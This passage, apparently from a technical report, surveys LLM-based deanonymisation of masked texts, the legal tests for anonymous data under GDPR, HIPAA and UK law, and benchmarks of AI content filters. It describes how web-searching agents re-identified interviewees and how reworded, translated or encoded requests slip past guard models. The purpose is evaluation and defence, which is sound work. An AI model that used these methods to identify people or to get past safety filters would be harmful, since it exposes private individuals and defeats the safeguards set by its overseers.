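The iterative anonymiser that Staab and colleagues published in 2025 did far better than the other methods when it was told exactly which details to hide. One language model guesses personal details from a text, another rewrites the passages that revealed them, and the two repeat the process. When Krčo and colleagues specified all 15 kinds of detail to hide, 2% of people were identifiable from texts in standard form and 18% from texts in non-standard form. When they named only five of the 15, chosen at random, the figures were 44% and 64%. With the list of categories that Presidio uses, they were 56% and 84%, slightly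 worse than Presidio itself. To get the best result, a hospital would have to know in advance which details could identify its patients.

These percentages are useful for comparing tools, but they don't estimate how many patients or applicants are at risk. The researchers chose people who are easy to single out. Before masking, each person's five quasi-identifiers alone gave a match at least a 90% chance of being correct. The researchers also calculated the identifications without trying to find anyone, and an attacker would still need another source that links the details to a name.

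*Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation* (Kim et al., 2026) found a similar gap between masking and protection in real documents. On 144 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, a trained detector masked 99.7% of the direct identifiers, but a language model could still infer about two-thirds of the personal details it had been able to learn from the originals. Many of these were details such as sex, nationality or occupation, which don't identify anyone on their own. Such inferences can still matter for the bank, because its tool could use them to rank applicants whom nobody has identified.

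### When the attacker can search the web

In December 2025 Anthropic published the transcripts of 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work. An AI system called Anthropic Interviewer had conducted the interviews, and Anthropic had removed some identifying details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, looked at the 125 interviews with scientists, 24 of which mentioned published work. Li used language models with web search to match six of those 24 interviews to specific publications, and checked each match by hand. Some of the publications were dissertations, which identify the interviewee because they have a single author. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

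Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". That is a fair answer about consent, although Li argues that participants may not have expected to be identifiable. Anthropic's reply also means the case doesn't show how well a serious attempt at anonymisation would have worked.

*AGENTDOXX* (Wen and Li, 2026) extended the search to all 1,250 interviews. It counted a match only if the system named the same person in at least three of four runs, with high confidence in at least two. This left 43 matches (3.4% of the interviews). Nobody has confirmed that these are the right people, and some correct matches may have failed the test.

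To measure success properly, Wen and Li needed interviews whose subjects' identities they knew. They found 822 people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum and linked to web pages about their work. A language model used details from those pages to write a fictional interview with each person about AI at work, describing employers and publications without naming them. Two other models flagged details that were still too revealing, and human reviewers dealt with those details and removed all personal names. Human judges shown a mix of these interviews and real ones guessed which were real with 49% accuracy, no better than chance.

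The researchers then told language models, in 15 configurations, to identify the interviewees. The five best configurations named the right person in 47% to 48% of the transcripts. Web search helped every model tested both with and without it, but three openly available models still named the right person in 15% to 28% of transcripts without it, using what they had learned in training. For six of the strongest configurations with web search, 89% to 97% of high-confidence answers were correct, so an attacker could discard most of the wrong answers by keeping only those.

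### Why masking failed for 85% in one test and 3% in another

To test defences, Wen and Li ran Presidio on 143 of the synthetic transcripts. At least one of twelve configurations still identified the interviewee in 85.3% of them. The 3.4% from the real interviews measures something different, so the two figures don't conflict.

All 143 transcripts came from people whom at least one configuration had already identified. The 85.3% is therefore how often masking failed to protect someone who was already exposed. It protected about one in seven. The 3.4% is a share of all interviewees, including many who said nothing distinctive. The 85.3% is good evidence that Presidio does little for the hospital's most at-risk patients, but it doesn't measure what share of all its patients someone could identify.

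The people in the synthetic and real interviews also differed. Everyone in the synthetic set had public web pages, which their interviews drew on, while many of the real interviewees probably have a smaller presence online. Even within the synthetic set, models confidently and correctly named 51% of professors, on average, and only 6% of actors, perhaps because large casts share the same credits while a professor's publications point to one person. Wen and Li warn against reading their results as an estimate for the population.

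The counting rules were also stricter for the real interviews. A masked synthetic transcript counted as identified if any of the twelve configurations succeeded. The average configuration identified 75.1% of the 143 transcripts before masking and 62.0% afterwards. Presidio changed only 0.42% of the characters, because most of the obvious identifiers were already gone. Ordinary wording, such as a job description next to a project and a period of time, revealed who people were.

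The bank's CVs contain a lot of such wording, and many applicants have public professional profiles to match it to. Most patients' medical histories aren't online, so a web search should identify fewer patients. The greater danger to patients may come from people who already know something about them. *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation* (Charpentier and Lison, 2025) tested how much such knowledge helps, using 127 court cases with the personal details masked. A small language model with a database of general legal documents and case summaries recovered about 15% of the masked details. When the database also contained the original judgments, the model recovered 57%. That is an extreme case, but a hospital employee with access to patient records would be in a similar position.

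### Replacing details instead of masking them

A detector can replace a true detail with a plausible false one, so that a search leads nowhere or to the wrong person. In the most direct test, Wen and Li replaced identifying details in the same 143 transcripts with false ones of the same type. The attackers' average success rate fell from 75.1% to 34.2%, a much larger drop than Presidio achieved. Eleven of the twelve attacker configurations could search the web. But at least one attacker still succeeded on 99 of the transcripts. Some models detected contradictions between the false details and the rest of the text, and treated the false details as transcription errors. The researchers also had a list of each person's true details, which made it easier to know what to replace.

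A false age or occupation in a hospital letter could mislead another doctor. *SurrogateShield* (Jathanna, 2026) describes software that replaces detected details with false ones on the user's own device, sends the altered text to the language model and restores the true values in the reply. In a test of 100 queries, a language model told to recover the original details recovered none, compared with 1.53% when they had been replaced with ordinary placeholders. The altered text also stayed closer in meaning to the original than text with placeholders did.

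In that test, the attacker only had to guess the values that the software had replaced, and Jathanna describes no web search. The test therefore doesn't show whether the remaining text identifies the user, which is what matters for Olivia Hart. The software does look for risky combinations such as ZIP code, birth date and sex, but her diabetes has to stay in the text for the model to write a sensible letter about it.

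### Rewriting guided by a simulated attacker

*LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) tested rewriting on real interviews, against attackers with web search. It used 53 Anthropic transcripts that the researchers had found to be identifiable. This is more than the 43 in the other study because a match could also be a small group, such as a paper's co-authors. Three models tried to identify the interviewees from versions produced by different tools. The table shows the range of results across the three models, and the share of the interview's analytical content that survived, as judged by another language model.

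| Method | Identified, out of 53 | Content kept |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite, detailed instructions | 23–33 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite, minimal instructions | 11–18 | 87.0% |
| Staab and colleagues' iterative anonymiser | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| AURA | 0–7 | 72.0–76.1% |
| Random word replacement, strongest setting | 0 | 0.0% |

AURA, the researchers' own system, first runs a language model with web search to find which details could identify the person. It then masks the passages that reveal those details, writes several replacements and keeps the version that reveals least. The search for identifying details seems to explain most of AURA's advantage. When AURA used only a fixed list of eight attributes, as the iterative anonymiser does, attackers identified between 3 and 14 people. This fits the finding of Krčo and colleagues that rewriting works well when the details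 to hide are known.

The detailed instructions did worse than the minimal ones, probably because they also told the model what to preserve. A hospital that asks a language model to anonymise a note while keeping everything clinically relevant might have the same problem.

AURA's result is the best evidence here that software can protect people from an attacker with web search. It comes from real interviews, but only 53 of them, and the researchers make no claim about stronger future models. The study is also not an independent check on the earlier ones, because Tianshi Li worked on all three. AURA lost about a quarter of the content, which a social scientist might accept in an interview but a doctor might not in a patient's notes.

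Rewriting can also leave other people exposed. The judgments that Oh and colleagues studied mention about four people each, but the iterative anonymiser was set to protect only the applicant. Using Claude Sonnet 4.5, it protected 47% of the applicant's details but only 36% of the details of everyone in the document. Simply telling GPT-4.1 to redact personal information protected 67% of everyone's details, compared with 36% when the anonymiser used the same model. Patient notes often mention relatives, so the hospital would need to include their details when measuring protection.

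### Older evidence that de-identification works

*A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2011) argued that the famous attacks had given de-identification an unfairly bad reputation. The review found 14 published attacks that had identified people. On average, the attackers identified 26% of the records, but most of the studies were small, and the plausible range was about 5% to 48%. The data's owner had followed a recognised de-identification standard in only two of the 14 cases. One of those two attacks was on health data, and it identified 0.013% of the records, or about 1 in 7,700.

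This supports careful de-identification and agrees with Golle's figures. HIPAA's Safe Harbor rule, one of the standards the review accepts, requires removing nearly all geographic detail below the state level and every part of a date except the year. Those details made Sweeney's combination so powerful. But this support comes from only one attack, and El Emam and colleagues concluded that there was too little evidence to say how well the standards work. Their search also ended in 2010, so none of the attackers had a modern language model, let alone one that could search the web.

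Safe Harbor would help Olivia Hart, but perhaps not enough. It would remove her town's name, so an outsider might have to search a region of, say, 10 million people instead of a town of 60,000. With the same made-up shares as before, about three people in that region would be 64-year-old women who had worked as midwives and had type 1 diabetes. That is still fewer than five, and a mention of her twin daughters would probably single her out again.

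## When removing identifiers changes the legal status of data

Moving an AI system to a lower risk tier reduces its owner's duties, but truly anonymous data falls outside privacy law altogether. Lawmakers and regulators in the EU, the US and the UK have each set a test for when data counts as anonymous, and none of them defines it by a recall figure.

All three distinguish in some way between anonymised data, which can no longer reasonably be tied to a person, and pseudonymised data, which still can be with additional information such as a list that matches codes to names.

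### The EU test

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. Under Recital 26 of its preamble, a person is identifiable if someone could identify them by means "reasonably likely to be used", given the cost, time and available technology. The most detailed interpretation of that phrase is in the draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators. According to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), the public could comment on the draft until 30 October 2026, so the wording may still change.

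The EDPB requires the likelihood of identification to be "insignificant", not zero. An assessor can ignore any method of identification that is impossible, takes disproportionate effort or is effectively prevented by law. The details are less promising for a good detector than this general standard suggests.

The standard protects each person separately, so a set of notes is anonymous only if the likelihood of being identified is insignificant for every patient in it. Otherwise the hospital has to treat the whole set as personal data, unless it can split off the risky notes and handle them separately. The EDPB gives a dataset that includes someone's name, email address or phone number as a clear example of data that isn't anonymous. Even Burkin's toolkit left a few identifiers in the nursing notes, and if one of them had been a patient's name, the set would not have been anonymous.

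The range of possible attackers is also wide and can include rogue employees, neighbours, journalists and cybercriminals, depending on who might get hold of the data. The EDPB cautions against arguing that nobody would be motivated to identify the patients, because motives are hard to prove and can change. A recipient's lack of skill isn't enough to rule out identification if the recipient could easily hire an expert. A legal ban only helps if it restrains the people concerned. In one of the EDPB's examples, a media company with outdated network security has to assume that hackers might break in and combine the data it shared with the data it kept.

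### Three checks on the masked notes

The EDPB proposes three checks for data whose status isn't obvious. Data that passes all three can safely be treated as anonymous. If it fails any of them, it needs further analysis but may still turn out to be anonymous.

"No Record Isolation" means that no combination of details in the data is unique to one person. Olivia Hart's notes fail this check even with every name masked, because her age, former job and diabetes together single her out. Most long patient histories would also fail.

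"No Linkage" means that nobody can match a record to other information about the same person. The EDPB thinks that records of a patient's temporary physiological state could meet this condition, as long as many patients have similar values and nothing else in the record identifies them. A list of blood pressure readings might therefore pass, but an account of someone's illness, work and family probably won't.

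"No Inference" means that nobody can use the data to draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about an individual. The EDPB suggests a way to check this when the reasoning is hard to trace. Let D be the original notes, D′ the same notes without Olivia Hart's, and A the anonymisation process. Suppose someone reads A(D) and concludes that she has been skipping her insulin. If A(D′) supports the same conclusion equally well, the conclusion is a generalisation about patients like her, and A(D) passes the check. If only A(D) supports the conclusion, it came from her own notes.

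An attack also has to be reliable enough to act on. The EDPB doesn't count an attack in which someone infers the salaries of a company's staff but gets only one right and can't tell which. The attacks in *AGENTDOXX* would be harder to dismiss, because the attackers' high-confidence answers were usually correct.

A PII detector mainly removes direct identifiers, and once those are gone, it does little to help with any of the three checks. Restricting access can do more. In another EDPB example, a research institute holds a table of patient data that someone could link to a patient only by knowing that the patient was included. Because the institute has strong security and its staff never dealt with the patients, it concludes that nobody likely to see the table would have that knowledge. The EDPB accepts this kind of reasoning but adds that access controls alone aren't enough, so the institute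 still has to examine what anyone who might gain access could do.

### Who holds the key

Whether data is personal can depend on who holds it. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, confirmed this in September 2025 in *EDPS v SRB* (*Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P*, 2025). After Banco Popular Español collapsed in 2017, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, invited shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should be compensated. It then sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymised form. Several people complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees privacy in EU institutions, that nobody had told them about Deloitte.

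The court held that pseudonymised data is not necessarily personal data "in all cases and for every person". If the pseudonyms prevent a recipient from identifying anyone, the data may not be personal for that recipient. But the SRB still had to tell people who might receive their comments, because that duty applied when the SRB collected the comments, and it knew then who had written them.

Suppose the hospital masks its notes, keeps the table that links each placeholder to a name, and sends the masked text to the company that runs the language model. Under the EDPB's draft, a company that processes data on someone else's behalf has to adopt the perspective of whoever decides how and why the data is used. The hospital can identify its patients, so in ordinary outsourcing the notes are personal data for its supplier too, even though the supplier can't look up the names. Under the draft, then,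 the hospital and its supplier can't use the first part of this ruling to treat the masked notes as anonymous.

The answer can be different for an independent research institute that receives extracts from patient records and decides for itself what to do with them. The institute can judge from its own position whether the extracts are personal data. But if it is reasonably likely to pass them on to someone who could identify the patients, they become personal data for the institute as well.

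For the hospital itself, the masked notes are pseudonymised at best, however high the filter's recall. The hospital has the originals, and it needs the link between notes and names to send each letter to the right patient.

The bank has a similar problem. The EDPB says that data is plainly not anonymous if someone is clearly using it to evaluate or influence a specific individual. It describes identifying a person as distinguishing them from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently. The bank's tool does this when it ranks applicants, and the bank later has to invite someone to an interview. A CV without a name is therefore still personal data while the bank is using it to choose whom to hire.

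Masking is more likely to produce anonymous data when nobody needs to trace the data back to an individual, for example when the hospital wants to count how many of its letters mention diabetes. Even then, the masking is subject to the GDPR, because the detector has to process the names to remove them. The hospital needs a legal basis for that step and should document how it tested the result. The EDPB also tells organisations not to call data "de-identified" if people are still identifiable.

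### When someone trains a model on the notes

A supplier might also use the masked notes to train the assistant's language model, which could then reproduce parts of them. In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB (2024) concluded that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous and that regulators should judge each case. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood both that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training data directly from it and that it would reveal such data in response to queries, whether or not the user was trying to obtain it.

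Cleaning the notes before training should reduce both likelihoods. But these conditions apply to the finished model, and the detector's recall on the training notes is only indirect evidence of whether the model meets them. A name the detector missed in forty notes may be easy to recover from the model, even if a name it missed once leaves no trace. To find out, the supplier would need to attack the model, and should look for recognisable descriptions of patients as well as names.

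### The proposed change to the definition

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR's definition of personal data as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Information would not be personal data for one organisation merely because another organisation could identify the person. The EDPB and EDPS (2026) urged lawmakers to reject the change, saying it would go beyond the court's rulings and "significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

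The proposed change to the EU's definition of personal data now looks unlikely to pass in its original form. In July, Tar (2026) reported in *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker* that Marina Kaljurand, who is drafting the European Parliament's position, opposes changing the definition. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states agreed in October to keep the existing definition and add a provision on pseudonymisation. An earlier working paper from the Council of the European Union, which represents the member states, proposed that the EDPB specify when pseudonymisation effectively prevents others from identifying people. Final negotiations can't begin until Parliament has agreed its own position.

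Even the Commission's version would have done little for the hospital, which can identify its own patients under any of these definitions, though it could have helped the hospital's suppliers more.

### HIPAA's list and its expert

In the US, a hospital can take patient data out of HIPAA's scope in two ways. One, called Safe Harbor, is to remove the 18 listed kinds of identifier. The list covers details of the patient and the patient's relatives, employers and household members, but not the doctor, so "Dr Lam" could stay in the note. The GDPR, however, protects Dr Lam as well.

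The rule requires the hospital to remove these identifiers and states no share that it may miss. For a detector with recall r, and a note with m listed identifiers, the chance that the detector removes them all is

P(nothing left) = rᵐ

if each miss is independent of the others. The cancer notes that Palacios and colleagues studied had about 53 identifiers each. With 98% recall, a detector would clear only about 34% of such notes completely and would leave an average of one identifier per note. For a short note with five identifiers, the chance rises to 90%. Real misses probably cluster in difficult notes, so more notes may come out clean than the formula predicts. But the hospital won't know which ones they are unless someone checks.

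Most of the identifiers in the cancer notes were dates. A leftover appointment date usually reveals much less than a leftover name, but a note with either still doesn't meet the Safe Harbor standard.

In another respect, Safe Harbor is much more lenient than the EU test. Once a hospital has removed the listed identifiers from a note, the remaining text disqualifies the note only if the hospital has "actual knowledge" that the text could identify the patient. Guidance from the US Department of Health and Human Services gives the example of a patient whose occupation is listed as former president of the state university. Under the same guidance, knowing about re-identification research doesn't amount to actual knowledge about a particular dataset. A hospital could therefore read in *RAT-Bench* how often masking fails and still rely on Safe Harbor, whereas the EDPB expects an assessment to keep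 up with the latest techniques.

Under HIPAA's other route, an expert in statistical methods must find that there is only a "very small" risk that an anticipated recipient could identify a patient from the data, alone or with other reasonably available information. The expert must also document the analysis. The department has set no number for "very small".

The expert can use a detector's miss rate as evidence and consider which identifiers it tends to miss, who will receive the notes and what those people could look up. The expert can also take into account that replacing detected names with realistic false ones makes any missed real name harder to spot. A hospital that wants to rely on automated masking is therefore probably better off with this route than with the list. The drawback is that this route depends heavily on the judgment of an expert whom the hospital chooses.

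HIPAA also allows the hospital to keep a code for matching de-identified records to patients, as long as the code isn't derived from information about them and the hospital doesn't disclose how to reverse it. Masked notes that fall outside HIPAA in an American hospital could therefore still be personal data in a European one.

### The motivated intruder

Olivia Hart has an NHS number, so her hospital is in England and the UK's version of the GDPR applies to her notes. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, recommends imagining a "motivated intruder" who wants to identify someone in the data. This person is reasonably competent but has no prior knowledge and no specialist skills such as hacking. They can use the internet, libraries and public records, and question people who might know more, but they don't commit crimes.

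A hospital can run this test by giving a capable person a sample of masked notes and asking them to name the patients. The result is more relevant than recall because it reflects everything left in the text. A missed pager number may be harmless, while an unmasked description of an unusual accident may be enough to find a newspaper report about it.

Language models make the intruder stronger without changing the definition. Anyone can now use a model that searches the web, so it counts as one of the intruder's ordinary resources, like the internet and the library. Li's cheap matching of interviews to publications suggests that a hospital would underestimate the risk if it gave its tester only a search engine.

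The intruder's lack of prior knowledge is a bigger limitation for the hospital. A stranger might fail to identify Olivia Hart from masked notes that a former colleague would immediately recognise as hers. If staff or local people might see the notes, the hospital should separately test whether someone who knows a patient could recognise them.

### Leaving privacy law and leaving a high tier

Even if the hospital did manage to produce notes that passed one of these tests, it would have shown only that the data no longer identifies patients. The assistant could still write the wrong dose, which can harm a patient even if the model never received the patient's name.

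The two questions can have opposite answers. A spam filter processes a great deal of personal data but faces few or no duties under the AI Act. The bank's tool would still be recruitment software even if its CVs were somehow truly anonymous. However, *EU Digital Omnibus*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, notes that the definition of personal data does matter in some parts of the Act. For instance, the provision on profiling applies only where a system processes personal data.

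An organisation's own risk tiers may depend more directly on the data. In the scheme of Liu and colleagues, the hospital's case for a lower tier depends on masked notes no longer being regulated data. They almost certainly still are under the GDPR, because the hospital can link each note to a patient. The assessor should therefore leave the data score at 3, which keeps the assistant in the top tier.

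## How content filters work and how often they fail

Filtering the hospital's drafts for harmful content is harder in one respect than detecting PII in them, because a name is still a name in almost any sentence, while whether a sentence is harmful can depend on who asked for it and what came before.

### Word lists, classifiers and judges

The simplest content filter blocks whatever matches a list of prohibited words or known items. Lists are fast and predictable, and they suit material that someone has already identified. OpenAI (2025) uses blocklists from partners such as the Internet Watch Foundation, alongside other tools, to detect child sexual abuse material. Lists work less well on ordinary language, because a list that blocks "overdose" would also stop a hospital from writing about overdoses.

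A trained classifier learns from texts labelled harmful or harmless and gives each new text a score, usually between 0 and 1. Many classifiers are "guard models", language models trained for this job, such as Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma. They can catch a threat that contains no rude words, but not reliably. In *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) found that Llama Guard missed 19% of the harmful prompts in categories where the harm is usually explicit and 83% in categories where it is usually implied. They suspect that the model relies partly on keywords.

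A judge is a language model that receives a written policy and decides whether a text breaks it. The owner can change the policy without retraining the model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes two open models built for this. Applying several policies at once is still difficult. On an internal test of that task, the larger model scored 46.3%, slightly better than OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5 with reasoning.

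A judge's performance also depends on its instructions. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested three sets of instructions on four general-purpose models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified about 75% of prompts correctly with a one-line instruction and 85% with a longer one, but two of the other models did best with the one-line instruction.

These filters can all check a finished answer. A streaming classifier checks the answer while the model is still writing and can stop it partway. It has to be cheap, because it runs again every few words. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe one that Anthropic built, called a linear probe. It reuses numbers that the language model has already computed while writing:

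p(harmful) = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the list of the model's internal numbers at that point in the text, w and b are weights learned from examples, and σ converts the result to a score between 0 and 1. In training, the researchers averaged the result over 16 consecutive tokens (words or parts of words) before applying σ, so that one odd word would not get a whole answer flagged.

### One request from start to finish

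Suppose the hospital checks requests as well as drafts. Olivia Hart has been in hospital after accidentally taking too much insulin, and a nurse asks the assistant to write to her family doctor. The PII detector masks her name. A trained classifier gives the request a score of 0.2 for harmfulness, below the hospital's threshold of 0.5, so the request goes to the model. (The scores are made up.)

A streaming classifier scores the letter as the model writes it, and the score never goes above 0.3. A judge then compares the finished letter with the hospital's policy and finds nothing prohibited. The software puts the name back and the letter goes out.

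Suppose an AI system writes a hospital letter that tells a patient to take 40 units of insulin, but her notes say 4. The content filters can work as designed and still miss the error, because the sentence is an ordinary medical instruction. To catch it, the hospital would need software that compares the letter with her notes, which a content filter doesn't do.

Filters also work better when they check the request and the answer together. "Yes, that's fine" is harmless if the question was about visiting hours, but it could be dangerous if the question was about doubling a dose.

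### Setting the threshold

Someone has to set a threshold to turn a classifier's score into a decision. A lower threshold catches more harmful text but also blocks more harmless text.

Alibaba's guard model, Qwen3Guard, shows how much a filter's settings can affect its error rates. It labels text safe, unsafe or controversial, and whoever deploys it decides whether to block controversial text. Harsh and colleagues measured a recall of 84.0% when controversial text was blocked and 46.8% when it was allowed. Their recall and precision figures imply false positive rates of 46% and 7% respectively. A vendor could therefore accurately quote the 84.0% recall and the 7% false positive rate, even though they come from different settings.

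*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) found even larger differences between models. Hu tested general-purpose language models as judges on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, from seven public benchmarks. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B missed 8% of the harmful items but flagged 85% of the harmless ones, including a person's description of coming out to their parents. OLMo 2 7B, an open research model, flagged 10% of the harmless items but missed 54% of the harmful ones, including a statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools.

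To compare such models, Hu adds up the cost of both kinds of error:

R = (1 − π) × false positive rate + π × λ × miss rate

where π is the share of items that are harmful and λ is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. With half the items harmful and both errors equally bad, the best of Hu's open models was Qwen2.5 32B, which flagged 19% of harmless items and missed 9% of harmful ones. If a miss is ten times as bad, Google's Gemma 2 9B comes out slightly ahead, with 27% and 7.5%. Neither is better in general. The hospital has to decide how much worse a harmful letter is than a delayed one.

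Another fair way to compare filters is to fix the false positive rate and measure how much each one catches. *ExpGuard* (2026) describes a filter for prompts about finance, health and law that caught 86.2% of harmful prompts when its threshold was set to block 1% of harmless ones. Developers can choose thresholds the same way. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic limited its filters' false positive rate to 0.5% or 5% on each of three sets of queries, then chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks within those limits.

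### The same filters in two benchmarks

Waibl and colleagues, none of whom works for a filter vendor, ran 24 filters and judges on a test they built from 1,100 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. Harsh and colleagues tested 14 open guard models on 79,331 prompts from four public collections. The table gives recall for six models that appear in both studies, with the false positive rate in brackets. All figures are percentages, and the two studies sometimes used different versions of a model.

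| | Waibl and colleagues | Harsh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, blocking controversial text | 94.9 (0.0) | 84.0 (46.0) |
| Granite Guardian (IBM) | 93.1 (0.3) | 68.8 (25.1) |
| WildGuard | 92.5 (0.3) | 73.8 (33.2) |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, smaller version | 89.0 (0.0) | 24.9 (7.2) |
| Llama Guard 4 | 70.4 (2.0) | 33.3 (11.0) |
| ShieldGemma, smallest version | 18.3 (0.0) | 45.5 (11.9) |

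(The false positive rates in the last column again come from published recall and precision. For most of these models, the paper's own tables of errors imply higher rates.)

On the first benchmark, the best filters look excellent. Qwen3Guard's 0.0% false-alarm rate is based on 300 harmless prompts and is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.3%. Filters that check a model's answers did about as well. Qwen3Guard caught 95.8% of 1,000 harmful answers and raised no false alarms on 300 harmless ones.

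Filters do much worse on the second benchmark, probably because it contains so many unclear cases, which Waibl and colleagues deliberately left out of theirs. Harsh and colleagues took 85% of their prompts from a collection of web text that an automated service had scored for toxicity. They counted anything above 0.5 as harmful, so items scored 0.49 and 0.51 got opposite labels. When they raised the threshold to 0.7, Qwen3Guard's recall rose to 92%, although its decisions had not changed. Many of the benchmark's labels therefore depend on another filter's scores, and some of the "misses" and "false alarms" may be cases where either label is reasonable.

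Waibl's results better show how a filter handles blatant material, while Harsh's suggest how much worse it may do on the ordinary, ambiguous text that most systems process. An assessor would want to know which kind of text is closer to the system's own traffic.

ShieldGemma scored low for a different reason. It covers only four types of harm, and Waibl and colleagues tested eleven. It caught 52% of the prompts about physical harm and none of those about hacking or invading someone's privacy. Broader filters have gaps too. OpenAI's free moderation tool caught 95% of the prompts about physical harm, but only 46% of those about privacy and 38% of those about fraud and manipulation. Because overall recall can hide a large gap in one category, an owner who wants credit for a filter should report recall for the harm that put the system in its tier.

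Buying a larger model doesn't reliably help. Harsh and colleagues found almost no relationship between a guard model's size and its recall.

### Prompts a filter has not seen before

Public benchmarks become less useful once developers have trained on them, deliberately or not. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared filters on 1,300 published prompts and 145 newly written ones. Qwen3Guard's accuracy was 91.0% on the published prompts and 33.8% on the new ones.

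The drop is large enough to undermine most claims based on public benchmarks, but novelty may not explain all of it. The new prompts were also less explicit than the published ones, and there were only 145 of them. The same family of models did very well on the prompts that Waibl and colleagues assembled, many of which were new. The family's results also vary between public collections. Harsh and colleagues found that Qwen3Guard caught all the harmful prompts in one well-known set but only 55% of those in another, where several weaker models caught 100%.

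Test text can also favour a particular filter in ways that are hard to notice. In the first run of *BELLS-O*, a small model from the French company Mistral caught about 97% of the harmful prompts, far more than any other system. Waibl and colleagues became suspicious because a modified Mistral model had written some of the prompts. After they had another model rephrase those prompts, the score fell to 94%, and no other system's score changed much. A vendor that tests its filter on text from its own language model may unintentionally get a similar advantage.

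### When the wording changes

A filter should give the same verdict on two sentences that mean the same thing. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) tested this on six guard models, which check a language model's answers. They had a small language model paraphrase each answer several times, discarded the paraphrases that changed the meaning, and counted how often at least one remaining paraphrase reversed the verdict.

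At least one paraphrase reversed the verdict for less than 1% of the answers that a guard model had confidently rated safe, but for between 36% and 75% of those it had confidently rated unsafe, depending on the model. In the latter cases, a harmful answer that the filter would have blocked could have got through if worded differently. The percentages for unsafe answers probably come from few examples, and because one reversal in a whole set of paraphrases is enough to count, the chance that any single rewording changes the verdict is lower. Still, nobody in this test was trying to get past the filter. Wording varies like this whenever a model answers the same question twice, so the result matters to the hospital even if every member of staff is honest.

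False alarms can also be arbitrary. One guard model gave a safety score of 0.98 to "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" but 0.41 to another polite refusal, which it therefore classified as unsafe. *Omni-UBench* (2026), a benchmark for filters that handle text, images and sound, also found that these filters are too sensitive to superficial wording.

Pinneri and Louizos reduced the problem by training the models to give similar scores to all paraphrases of an answer. The reversal rate, averaged over confident and uncertain verdicts, fell from 28–51% to 7–25%, and accuracy on a separate benchmark rose for five of the six models. The improvement carried over only partly to writing styles absent from the training data. For two of the models, fewer verdicts changed from unsafe to safe, but more changed from safe to unsafe.

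Requests are harder to filter when someone has deliberately disguised them. Waibl and colleagues also tested systems on requests that were reworded, misspelt, translated into a less common language or written in another encoding. The table compares recall on plain and disguised requests, with the false positive rate in brackets, for five general-purpose models acting as judges and one commercial filter, Lakera Guard.

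| | Plain requests | Disguised requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 89.5 (0.3) | 90.5 (15.9) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 93.5 (0.3) | 88.2 (14.7) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.1 (0.9) | 86.9 (15.6) |
| Ministral 3B | 92.9 (1.7) | 74.4 (29.3) |
| Mistral Large 3 | 90.4 (0.1) | 68.2 (6.1) |
| Lakera Guard | 89.6 (20.3) | 95.3 (81.9) |

Recall fell for most of the general-purpose models, and the false positive rate rose for all of them. Lakera Guard caught the most disguised requests, largely because it flagged almost everything that looked disguised, including harmless questions in the same form. Only part of the disguised set consists of the plain requests in a new form, so the two columns are not a direct before-and-after comparison. The averages also hide some very weak results. In one category of disguise, 17 of the 19 systems caught fewer than half of the harmful requests.

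Newer or larger models in the same family mostly raised fewer false alarms on these requests but rarely caught more of the ones they should have flagged, so the hospital can't assume that upgrading its judge will reduce misses.

How much this matters depends on who uses the system. The hospital's nurses have little reason to disguise a request. An applicant submitting a CV to the bank's tool has more reason to do so, and anyone can use a public chatbot.

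### Filters in other languages

Most filter tests are in English, including those of Hu and of Harsh and colleagues. *UbuntuGuard* (2026) tests guard models on policies for African languages. Every model family scored highest in the English version, where the best reached 98.6 out of 100 on a combined measure of precision and recall. *UbuntuGuard* calls such English results a "deceptive ceiling" because they didn't carry over to the other languages.

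*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes the development of a guard model, also reports that a filter can do well in English and much worse in other languages because its training never covered them. The developers tested each version on about 29,000 examples in 17 languages. Sometimes a change that reduced misses in English increased false alarms in the other languages. The developers also had to prevent the model from treating non-Latin script itself as a sign of danger, which would have blocked harmless messages from particular groups of people.

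English is not always the safest language, though. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) tested how well language models themselves refuse harmful requests in ten languages. Of 61 model configurations, 22 were easier to misuse in English than in languages with little training data. The study tested refusals, not separate filters, so it doesn't contradict *UbuntuGuard*. But it is a reason not to assume that accuracy falls by a standard amount outside English, and the hospital should at least test its filter in every language in which it writes letters.

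### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

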